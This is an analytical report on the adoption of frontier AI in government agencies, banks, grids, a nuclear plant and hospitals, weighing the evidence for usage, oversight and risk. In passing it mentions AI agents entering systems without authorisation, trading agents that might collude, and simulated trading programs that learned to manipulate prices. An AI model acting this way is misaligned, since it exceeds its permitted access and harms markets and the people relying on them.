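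The companies expect agencies to keep paying. Anthropic estimates that its 40% discount will save the government $1 billion. If that figure is 40% of the full price, the company expects to sell usage with a list price of $2.5 billion for $1.5 billion. GSA's claim of about $1.4 billion in savings from the earlier AI deals deserves more caution, because an agency saves money on a $1 chatbot only if it would otherwise have paid full price, and many agencies would not have.

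### What the official counts include

The number of generative AI uses at 11 civilian agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (July 2025). GAO reviewed the lists of AI uses that the agencies had submitted to the White House budget office and confirmed with each agency which ones involved generative AI. The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for much of the increase, going from seven to 116.

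Many of these projects had barely begun. In 84 of the 282, the agency had only written down a need and what it wanted the tool to do. Another 75 were still in acquisition or development. The other 123 were being tested, in use or already retired, so fewer than half of the projects can have been in use. A chatbot for a whole department also counts the same as a tool for three analysts. The count shows that interest in generative AI spread very quickly, but it stops before the first OneGov deal.

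The budget office's 2025 inventory is more recent and covers far more agencies, but it includes AI of every kind. It lists 3,611 uses, which Government Executive called a 105% increase from the year before, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the increase at nearly 70%.

They disagree because the 2024 inventory exists in two versions. The first listed 1,757 uses. Officials later added about 370 more, according to FedScoop's *Generative AI use is ‘escalating rapidly’ in federal agencies, GAO finds*, and PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the final total as 2,133. From that total, the count rose 69% to 3,611 in 2025. Government Executive compared the complete 2025 list with the incomplete 2024 one, so the lower figure is correct.

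Even the 69% rise overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's reported uses went from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed how it reported research projects, not how much AI it used. Without NASA, the rise is about 51%. Other agencies have reported too little. The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although a 2022 law requires one every year, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

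The inventory has a bigger weakness as a measure of frontier models, which is that agencies don't have to report every use of ordinary commercial software separately. OMB considered that impractical, so its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them declare such products in a consolidated form. A department that gives ChatGPT to 50,000 people may add nothing to the inventory's 3,611 entries, while a small laboratory project adds one. Government Executive found Microsoft's Copilot, which runs largely on OpenAI's models, in 102 entries and Claude in 25. Together they make up less than 4% of the list, but that figure doesn't measure their share of the work.

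Like GAO's count, the inventory includes many uses that are not yet in service. Brookings calculated that, among uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were in a pilot or at an earlier stage. Agencies had retired roughly 9% of the total. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting.

### Access and use

GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The civilian workforce, excluding the Postal Service, is a little over two million, so this figure must include military personnel or count some people more than once. It counts everyone with access, including people who have never opened the tools.

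Eric Ueland, a senior budget official, made a more careful statement. He said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That group has 24 agencies, so at least 19 had done so. This is good evidence that frontier models were widely available by the end of 2025, but not that they were routinely used.

Most evidence of use comes from the companies and agencies themselves. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude and that usage across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. The company doesn't give a starting figure, so this could mean growth from 500 users to 10,000, or from 50,000 to a million.

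The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the military, has published more than most agencies. In August 2026 it announced that VA ChatEHR, a chatbot that helps staff navigate a new medical records system, had answered more than 53,000 questions from over 8,000 users since April, MeriTalk reported. That is between six and seven questions per user in about four months. Staff seem to consult it when they get stuck, which is reasonable for a help tool, but they don't seem to depend on it.

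VA GPT, the department's general chatbot, has many more users. Every VA employee can use it, and the department says it has onboarded more than 95,000, or roughly one in five. According to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*, users say it saves them two to three hours a week.

### What agencies do with AI

Some of those VA employees treat patients. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a report by the department's internal watchdog, gives the best public account of how a general-purpose model entered sensitive civilian work. VA offers two chat tools that staff may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Both are general-purpose language models that were not built for medicine.

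A doctor might paste the transcript of an appointment into VA GPT, ask for a visit note, correct the draft and put it in the patient's record. The inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and judged 79 to be clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care. Staff chose which prompts to share, so these figures don't show how much of all VA GPT use is clinical, and the department has no way to measure that.

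VA's AI leaders compared the tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new documents instead of pointing to existing ones. VA had also left both tools off its list of high-impact uses, for which the budget office requires extra safeguards. But the list included a purpose-built tool that listens to appointments and drafts the same kind of note.

Mistakes in this work would be hard to find afterwards because VA cannot identify which records a model helped to write. The inspectors searched VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That is very weak evidence of safety, because the form had no category for AI and the person filling it in might not know that a chatbot had written the note. The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found invented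 content at a rate of 1.5%, with 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. VA had no comparable figure for its own tools.

Clinicians were using a chatbot to write notes long before anyone had decided which notes it could be used for. The department has agreed to define which clinical uses it permits, with a target date of April 2027. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to process their interview transcripts, then checked the results against the originals.

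VA's best-known AI success, Automated Decision Support, relies mainly on older forms of automation. It gathers evidence from a veteran's file to help staff decide a disability claim. FedTech credits it with helping to cut the average processing time from 141 days to 81. VA reported that it decided 94% of individual issues accurately, but only 83% of whole claims. The two figures are consistent if a typical claim contains about three issues, because the chance of getting all three right is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 83%. These rates describe the work of staff and software together, so they don't show which made the mistakes.

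Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, also uses AI to check more claims than its staff could. It receives four to five million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, so there are 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day for each investigator. About 250 models run daily to flag suspicious billing. They look for patterns, such as a clinic billing for more appointments than could fit in a day, and pass the worst cases to a person. This is conventional machine learning and doesn't require anything like ChatGPT. Officials say the government got back $14 for every $1 it spent on preventing fraud in 2024, although that figure covers the whole effort, not only the models.

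The evidence of benefits is more convincing for the older systems. Each does one job, and the agency was already measuring the outcome in days or dollars before it adopted the system. A general chatbot does hundreds of small jobs that nobody measured before, so the evidence for its benefits comes mostly from users' estimates of the time they saved. Reports that mix the two kinds of AI can easily credit frontier models with gains that came from the older systems.

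### Traces in public documents

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried to measure governments' use of language models without relying on what governments choose to disclose. They collected 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources and looked for text that a model had probably written. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

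The four American sources were:

- *Military Review*, a US Army journal
- news from DARPA
- documents mentioning AI in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules
- news from the White House science office

The six Chinese sources were:

- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the science ministry's work briefings
- commentary in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*
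- ministry documents about AI on the central government's website
- documents about AI from the State Council, China's cabinet, on the same website
- official commentary on AI policy, also on that website

Pangram, a commercial detector, split each document into passages, classified each passage as human or AI, and scored the document from 0 to 1 by the share it classified as AI-written. The average score for each source was close to zero in 2021. By 2026, the yearly averages for four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing.

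The signs of AI writing were clearest at the Cyberspace Administration (average score 0.13), the Chinese science ministry (0.11) and *Military Review* (0.10). For all three, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero. DARPA's news scored 0.08, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.20 because the 2026 sample had only 13 items. The Federal Register documents and the White House science office showed no sign of AI writing.

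An average of 0.10 could mean that a model wrote a tenth of every article or all of one article in ten. A model wrote at least some documents in full. One commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's site, about digital services for foreign visitors, scored 1.00.

The result is good evidence that some official writers in both countries now use language models, and it is especially valuable for the military and for China, which the American inventories don't cover. It is much weaker as a comparison of the two governments, because the documents differ in kind, few independent researchers have checked the detector's accuracy in Chinese, and Pangram helped to fund the study. *Military Review* also publishes essays by individual officers and outside researchers, who may have used a chatbot at home. The method detects only the use of models for writing, so it would miss an official who uses a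 model to summarise 200 pages and then writes the memo without one.

### Britain and Australia

The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Both set out plans to explore using AI in public services, but neither is legally binding or an order for software. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that about 2,500 staff at the Ministry of Justice would get ChatGPT.

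Britain's trials are more informative than its agreements. In the last three months of 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. VA GPT's users report similar savings of two to three hours a week, or 24 to 36 minutes a day. Both figures are users' own estimates, and people may be poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

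The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot, which ran over the same months with 1,000 licences, more thoroughly, using observed tasks and interviews as well as questionnaires. Staff finished some writing and summarising faster, but the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. A gain may have gone undetected, since three months is short and a department's output is hard to measure, but the result means that 26 minutes multiplied by the number of civil servants can't be treated as a saving.

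Australia ran one of the earliest large trials of Copilot, from January to June 2024, with about 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies. Most participants said it helped them work faster, especially when summarising documents and writing first drafts. Only about a third used it every day.

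## How far have banks and financial markets put frontier models to work?

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the US, gave its staff a frontier model about 17 months before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. In July 2024 it told many employees in its asset and wealth management division they could use LLM Suite, its own version of ChatGPT, to write, summarise documents and solve problems with spreadsheets. Fortune (2024) reported that the bank told them in an internal memo to think of it as a research analyst.

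US banks had an advantage over most government offices because they had worked under formal guidance on checking their models since 2011. But regulators wrote that guidance with statistical models in mind, such as those that estimate a borrower's chance of default, and a chatbot does a very different job.

### From one division to the whole bank

More than 60,000 JPMorgan employees had LLM Suite by early August 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war* (2024). The bank barred them from using outside tools such as Claude or the public ChatGPT to keep client data on secure servers, according to FStech's *JPMorgan launches in-house AI chatbot as research analyst*.

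JPMorganChase says the platform went from zero to 200,000 "onboarded users" within eight months, so by about spring 2025. AI News reported the same number of employees using it daily. Both figures can be right only if almost everyone with an account uses it every day, which is far from true on GenAI.mil. JPMorgan's staff chose to sign up, so they may well be more eager to use it, but it is safer to treat 200,000 as the number of people with access.

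Even so, JPMorgan's LLM Suite had probably reached routine use by 2025. In October 2025, Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, told CNBC that the bank updated the platform every eight weeks and was moving to agents for complex tasks, according to CeFPro Connect's *Inside JPMorgan's AI push* (2025).

The bank also expects its operations staff to shrink by at least 10%, AI News reported. Cuts like that can make a bank dependent on AI, because the people who knew how to do the work have left. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a global survey of financial firms, lists "collective forgetting" among the risks, meaning that staff forget how to step in manually when they may need to in a crisis.

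### What the surveys count

JPMorgan is much larger than most banks and much more willing to talk about its AI. The best evidence on other firms comes from a British survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run every two years.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the 118 firms that replied were using some kind of AI in November 2024. Foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier ones, made up 17% of the uses. The most common type was gradient boosting, a much older method that combines many small decision trees and suits jobs such as scoring loans. About 55% of all uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 12% of their foundation-model uses and 16% of all AI uses as highly material, meaning that an error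 could seriously affect the business or its customers.

In the next survey, which the regulators published on 26 October 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The share of firms using AI had risen to 86%. Generative AI's share had roughly tripled since the previous survey, but the comparison is inexact because the regulators changed the question and a different set of 196 firms answered. Ten of those firms reported 43% of all the systems, so a few large banks may have strongly affected the total. Still, the increase is too big for the changes in the survey to explain all of it.

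Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% had agents that support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time.

The similarity between that 2% and the 2024 figure doesn't show that nothing has changed, because the earlier figure was a share of uses and the later one is a share of firms. The headline figure of 80% includes firms whose tools only recommend actions for people to carry out. The 46% is a better guide to how many firms have tools that can act on their own, although an agent that acts "within predefined rules" might only be sorting help-desk tickets.

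Surveys in Hong Kong show that reported adoption depends heavily on the sample and the wording. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reported that 13% of financial institutions had adopted agents, based on a survey that researchers at the city's Academy of Finance ran between January and July 2026. The securities regulator found 30% among 20 large financial groups in July and August, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*. Many British firms probably count as an agent something that a Hong Kong bank would call an assistant, which is a more likely explanation for the sixfold gap between them than British firms being that much more advanced.

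| Use | Furthest stage with good evidence by late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistants | In routine use | 200,000 people onboarded at JPMorgan alone |
| Coding | Able to act | One of the two most widely deployed kinds of agent in the UK survey, and such agents normally edit and run code |
| Compliance | Available, with agents mostly planned | 86% of Hong Kong institutions use generative AI for it or plan to, mainly against financial crime |
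| Customer service | Able to act, at a minority of firms | 16% of UK firms use agents for automated customer messages, or 34% including plans |
| Trades, payments and customer approvals | Rarely permitted | At most 9% of UK firms use agents for any of these or expect to within a year |

Banks have been most cautious about using AI where a mistake can move money. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). They have used AI more freely for code. Code that runs a payment system can also move money, but programmers can test it before it goes live.

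### How banks check a model

Model risk management is the set of checks a bank uses to try to catch a model's errors before they lose it money. Suppose a model estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default. The bank lists it in an inventory that records each model's purpose and limits. People independent of the developers then validate the model by examining its assumptions and data and comparing its predictions with what happened. If it gave 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default each and 50 defaulted instead of about 30, the validators would look for the reason. The bank repeats the comparison for as long as it uses the model, because a model that worked in a boom may fail in a recession.

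The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for critical questioning of a bank's models. The people who question a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

A vendor's general-purpose model causes problems at each step. The bank can list ChatGPT in its inventory, but its staff may use it for hundreds of jobs with quite different risks. Validators can't examine the training data, because the developer keeps it secret. They often have no outcome to compare with the output either. A default shows up in the accounts, but nobody may ever notice that a summary of a 90-page contract left out the important clause. The vendor also changes the model. A bank can often stay on one version for a while, but vendors eventually withdraw old ones.

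The Federal Reserve's guidance allows for vendors not sharing their code or data, but still describes sound practice as understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance. That is realistic with a credit-score supplier whose main customers are banks, but much less so with a frontier developer, for which any one bank is a small customer.

British firms' answers suggest that few of them deeply understand the AI systems they get from outside suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that only 24% relied on deep technical understanding for these systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For the outside systems that mattered most, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms now rely on outside suppliers for 53% of their highly material systems, up from 35% two years earlier.

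When the Bank of England met bankers and insurers in late 2025, several participants said their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Some suggested focusing less on how a model works inside and more on testing, monitoring and limiting what the whole system does.

This is sensible, since a bank doesn't need the training data to test results. It could run every new version of the model on 500 old customer complaints that experienced staff have already classified. But the test would cover only complaints, and it works only if firms keep testing after launch. In the 2026 survey, only around half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews.

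### What supervisors changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, but the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. A footnote describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators planned a separate request for information about AI model risk, according to *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026). The Pentagon had made the same exception in its December 2024 test manual.

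The exclusion is defensible because it spares banks from writing validation reports that claim to explain a model nobody at the bank can inspect. The footnote also tells banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need, and regulators can still act against unsafe practices. But the new guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the regulators do not expect it to matter much to most banks with less than $30 billion in assets. So a US bank can put a chatbot into important work without falling short of any model-risk standard its supervisors share.

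British supervisors kept their general principles on model risk instead of writing special rules for generative AI, an approach that several of the firms at the roundtables called pragmatic. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden rejected that description in an April letter to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The EU's AI Act goes further than either country, but the EU has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses.

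The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. Some firms had added governance only after deployment, or had not adapted their monitoring when their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The regulator expects firms to keep fallback options and to know when they rely on a single model. It also said firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses. This reporting requirement could matter more than the examples, because a model's errors are hard to trace without a category for them, as inspectors found at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

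### Could many firms make the same mistake at once?

All these checks happen inside one firm, so they would miss the danger of many firms going wrong together. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that this could happen if many firms rely on a few suppliers and similar models.

Suppose ten banks each use a model with a one in 100 chance of misreading a particular central bank announcement. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five of them misread it is about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same model and it fails the same way for each, the chance is one in 100. A validator at any of the banks would measure the same 1% error rate in both cases, and might reasonably approve the model.

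The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, took up the issue in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee worries that many agents responding to similar information could make prices more volatile and cash scarcer. Committee member Jonathan Hall also warned that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Hall did not call for new regulations. He compared AI agents to the human agents that investors have always had to supervise.

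There is good evidence that firms share suppliers. In the 2026 survey, the three largest providers of model connections accounted for 54% of reported relationships, and the three largest cloud and computing providers for 79%. But these figures don't measure how similar the firms' decisions are. Two banks that buy from the same developer may use different model versions, feed them different documents and ask them different things, and nobody has published a measurement of how often their errors coincide.

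Evidence about trading comes from simulations. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton business school study in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to one another. The description matches work by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, whose programs learned by trial and error and were not language models. The study is a reason to test trading agents together before using them, but few banks are close to doing so.

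A shared error could reach the market sooner through people acting on a model's output. If analysts at 50 firms ask the same model to summarise the same announcement, the firms may all sell for the same wrong reason, even though a person approved every trade. Investors copied one another long before AI, so selling caused by a shared model error would be hard to spot in the data.

The best-supported version of the worry is a breakdown that hits many firms at once, because it doesn't depend on any theory about how models behave. The Bank of England said in a report that recent outages in Microsoft's and Google's cloud services had shown why financial firms should not rely on one provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In the 2026 survey, many firms said their cloud suppliers were both highly critical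 and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

### Mythos Preview and the race to patch

Financial firms were already uneasy about AI when 2026 began. The Bank of England's survey of systemic risks, published on 1 April, found that significantly more firms considered AI the most challenging risk to manage, according to *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI* (Davidson, 2026).

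Days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, including JPMorgan, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called the heads of the biggest US banks to a meeting about the risk.

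A bank that doesn't use frontier models still faces this risk, since attackers may use them. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased cyber risks to financial stability. In the autumn survey, 57% of British respondents rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. In Hong Kong, 90% of the large groups that the securities regulator surveyed were using or assessing frontier models for cyber defence.

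Using models for defence also exposes banks to new risks, however. A model can search a bank's systems for vulnerabilities only if the bank gives it access to those systems, and the results would show an attacker where to break in. On 2 September the FCA and the Bank of England both published material on using such models. Much of it concerned the harness, meaning the tools, controls and data that surround the model, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. Firms had told the regulators that the usefulness of the results depended more on the harness than on the model itself. One practical difficulty was deciding how much of the organisation's information to let the model see.

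Neither regulator introduced new rules. Finding flaws helps a bank only if it can fix them. If a model finds 1,000 weaknesses and the bank's team can repair 50 a week, the repairs will take 20 weeks, and an attacker with a similar model could find some of the same weaknesses on the first day.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has asked for help from outside the financial sector. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that in a November speech he called for "more extensive model testing" before and after release, and for better reporting of incidents. Later that month he said that countries needed to cooperate on such testing, and that China in particular should take part.

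## How far have frontier models reached power, water and hospital operations?

The organisations that run power grids, water plants and hospitals use language models for office work and, in a few places, to advise the people who run a process. They have been at least as cautious about letting a model control machinery as banks have been about letting one move money. No frontier model has been publicly confirmed to control such machinery.

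At a water treatment plant, a model does office work if it drafts the monthly report on chlorine levels. It gives advice if it reads the latest measurements and suggests that the operator raise the chlorine dose. It has direct control if it changes the dose itself. An error in the report may embarrass the company, but the wrong dose could make people ill before anyone notices.

Engineers often describe such a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges its equipment in levels from the sensors up to the office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses these levels to show where different kinds of AI usually fit. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries.

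| Level | At a water plant | Typical or possible AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents, among other kinds |
| 3 | Site-wide records and maintenance planning | Models that predict when equipment will need repair |
| 2 | Operators' screens and alarms | Models that spot early signs of a fault |
| 1 | Controllers that run the pumps | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
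| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | None, but the sensors supply data for training |

The AI at the lower levels is mostly predictive machine learning, such as a model that learns how a pump vibrates in the weeks before a bearing fails. Utilities were using software like this long before ChatGPT, and reports on "AI in infrastructure" often count it together with language models.

In January, ThinkLabs AI (2026) announced that, in work with the utility Southern California Edison, its software could process a year of hourly power flows on more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. The release mentions "AI-powered agents" and a Microsoft AI platform, but the core of the system is a simulation trained on tens of thousands of power-flow scenarios.

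### Document search at Diablo Canyon

In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced what it called the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear power plant, at Diablo Canyon in California. The tool, Neutron Enterprise from the start-up Atomic Canyon, helps staff find documents.

Atomic Canyon trained a set of models called FERMI on about 53 million pages from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The models turn each passage, and an engineer's question, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An engineer looking for records of a valve that sticks can therefore find a report that the valve "failed to reseat", which a keyword search would miss. The company's founder, Trey Lauderdale, described the software as essentially an AI-powered search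 engine, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*.

Neutron also writes short summaries of what it finds. FERMI produces numbers rather than text, so another model must write the summaries, and press accounts don't name it. Diablo Canyon is therefore good evidence that generative AI has entered a nuclear plant, but not that a frontier model has.

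PG&E's tool at first let staff search only public NRC documents, and the company planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). The software runs on eight Nvidia chips at the plant with no cloud access, and its summaries don't change the documents. By autumn 2025 all 1,300 employees had access to the tool.

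The worker doing the search is the main check on the results. If the tool finds four of the five relevant documents, the worker has no reason to keep looking. Lauderdale argued that a failed search carries little risk because the worker can go back to the old way of looking, but that argument covers searches that find nothing, not ones that find only some of the documents.

Atomic Canyon finished testing FERMI in September 2024, but the public accounts don't include an error rate for Neutron. The company briefed the NRC voluntarily. The plant's state-appointed safety committee learned of the project from the news, sent a representative on two visits in December 2024 and January 2025, and found no safety concerns. Those visits took place months before staff were due to use Neutron on the plant's own documents, so the committee's finding applied to an earlier, simpler use.

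The benefits are also uncertain. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, or roughly 13 minutes a week per employee. *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI*, a summary of a news report, says Neutron cut one search for safety-valve records from 180 days to 40. The original Business Insider report (2026) said a team "could" do it in 40 days, which may be only an estimate.

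Atomic Canyon has since launched an assistant for the whole US nuclear fleet. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon had told Utility Dive that the original tool could eventually be used more directly in building and operating plants. Lauderdale told The Markup that, for the time being, there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant.

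### Outage requests on California's grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for about 80% of the state. It uses "outage" to mean that a piece of equipment is out of service, often for planned maintenance. Headlines about AI managing California's outages therefore refer largely to checking requests to take equipment out of service. A careless approval could still do harm. If two power lines into a city are down for repair on the same day, a fault on a third could overload the remaining lines.

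In 2025 CAISO, California's grid operator, began a pilot of Genie, a tool built by Open Access Technology International (OATI), an existing software supplier. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two CAISO officials, write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that Genie would read past requests and operating procedures, flag anomalies in new requests and recommend next steps. Operators would still make the final decision. The officials compare the technology to the model behind ChatGPT but don't name the model Genie uses. That model runs in OATI's own data centres, so it may be a downloadable one that OATI adapted.

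OATI first met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked, then created synthetic test cases, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. In July 2025 operators were testing four agents, including one that picked out important keywords and one that looked for similar past outages. They tested the agents one at a time, which makes errors easier to trace. CAISO was still working out how to define success and planned to measure time saved first.

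Genie was in production by the summer of 2026, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an OATI executive's account of a conference panel. CAISO, which oversees reliability for much of the western US, receives more than 700 new requests a day. Reviewing them takes staff about 40 hours, or three to four minutes each. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes.

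Reviewers can see the evidence behind each recommendation and have the final say, but they may not catch the errors Genie misses. Khuhro gives no miss rate for Genie, but suppose five of 500 requests contain a serious error and Genie flags four of them. A reviewer then has to find the fifth among 496 requests that look fine, with only a few minutes for each. When asked how to test for missed events, the panel's speakers recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people as a second check.

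Grid operators have an advantage over most users of language models because they already own software that simulates the physics of the grid. Researchers from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a design in which an agent runs its recommendation through such a simulation. That check could catch an unsafe switching plan, but not an outage that someone entered with the wrong date.

More tools of this kind may follow. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI to support grid operators in real time.

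### Clinical notes in hospitals

Hospitals have adopted language models more widely, especially as ambient scribes. With the patient's permission, the scribe records and transcribes an appointment, and a language model drafts the visit note. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. In August 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, said it would offer Abridge's scribe to doctors at its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Microsoft announced in 2023 that its own scribe used OpenAI's GPT-4, which makes that scribe a clearer example of a frontier model than Neutron or Genie.

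Scribes have also had better tests. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA's health system to work for two months with Microsoft's scribe, with a rival called Nabla, or without a scribe. Nabla cut the time doctors spent writing notes by about 10% compared with having no scribe, while Microsoft's tool made no significant difference. The trial assessed accuracy by asking the doctors, who said clinically significant mistakes happened "occasionally", but they could report only the mistakes they noticed.

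The study of AI-written notes cited by inspectors at the Department of Veterans Affairs found invented content in 1.5% of sentences. If those sentences were spread evenly, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in some notes, which would lower that chance, but a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would still see invented content regularly.

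Writing clinical notes is administrative work, but other doctors use the notes to make treatment decisions. If an AI scribe leaves out an allergy and nobody notices, the next doctor may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

No public case from the water sector is documented in similar detail. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and a small utility has little reason to announce that its manager uses a chatbot. Office use of chatbots is probably common, but that is a guess.

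### Direct control

No frontier model is publicly known to directly control machinery in a power system, a water plant or a hospital. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that none does, because companies in this field like to advertise their firsts. For example, OATI told the press that Genie was, to its knowledge, "the first instance of AI supporting real grid operations", according to Government Technology. Putting a language model in control of a substation would be a much bigger first. But private operators don't have to publish their uses of AI, and some equipment now comes with AI built in, so a small or undisclosed case could exist.

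Older kinds of AI already control machinery. In 2018 Google let a machine-learning system adjust the cooling in its data centres. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that software trained by trial and error had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Each had a narrow job and a result that sensors could measure, which made it far easier to test than a general-purpose model.

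The closest known case in health care is outside hospitals. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from a start-up called Doctronic renews certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The software doesn't control a machine, but its decisions take effect without human approval, so it has more autonomy than Neutron or Genie.

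### Why operational technology moves slowly

Much of the work in operational technology (OT) doesn't require a language model. For example, a protective relay has to disconnect a faulty power line within a fraction of a second. Simple logic does this well, and a language model would be too slow because it takes longer than that to produce its first word.

Industrial controllers may also stay in service for 20 years or more, and CISA notes that many older systems lack standard data formats and the computing power that AI needs. A utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to change a controller, while a bank can connect a model to a database in an afternoon.

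Safety certification is a further obstacle. The second highest of the four levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, allows fewer than one dangerous failure for every 1,000 times a system is needed. Engineers assess a fixed design against that requirement. Language models don't fit this process well, because vendors keep releasing new versions and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs.

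Operators also separate their control networks from the internet to keep attackers out, a precaution that matters more now that AI agents have entered systems without authorisation. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a way back in, so that a model can read the pressure in a pipe but can't send a command to the valve. Isolation may delay adoption less as downloadable models improve, because a model run on site, as at Diablo Canyon, doesn't need the cloud.

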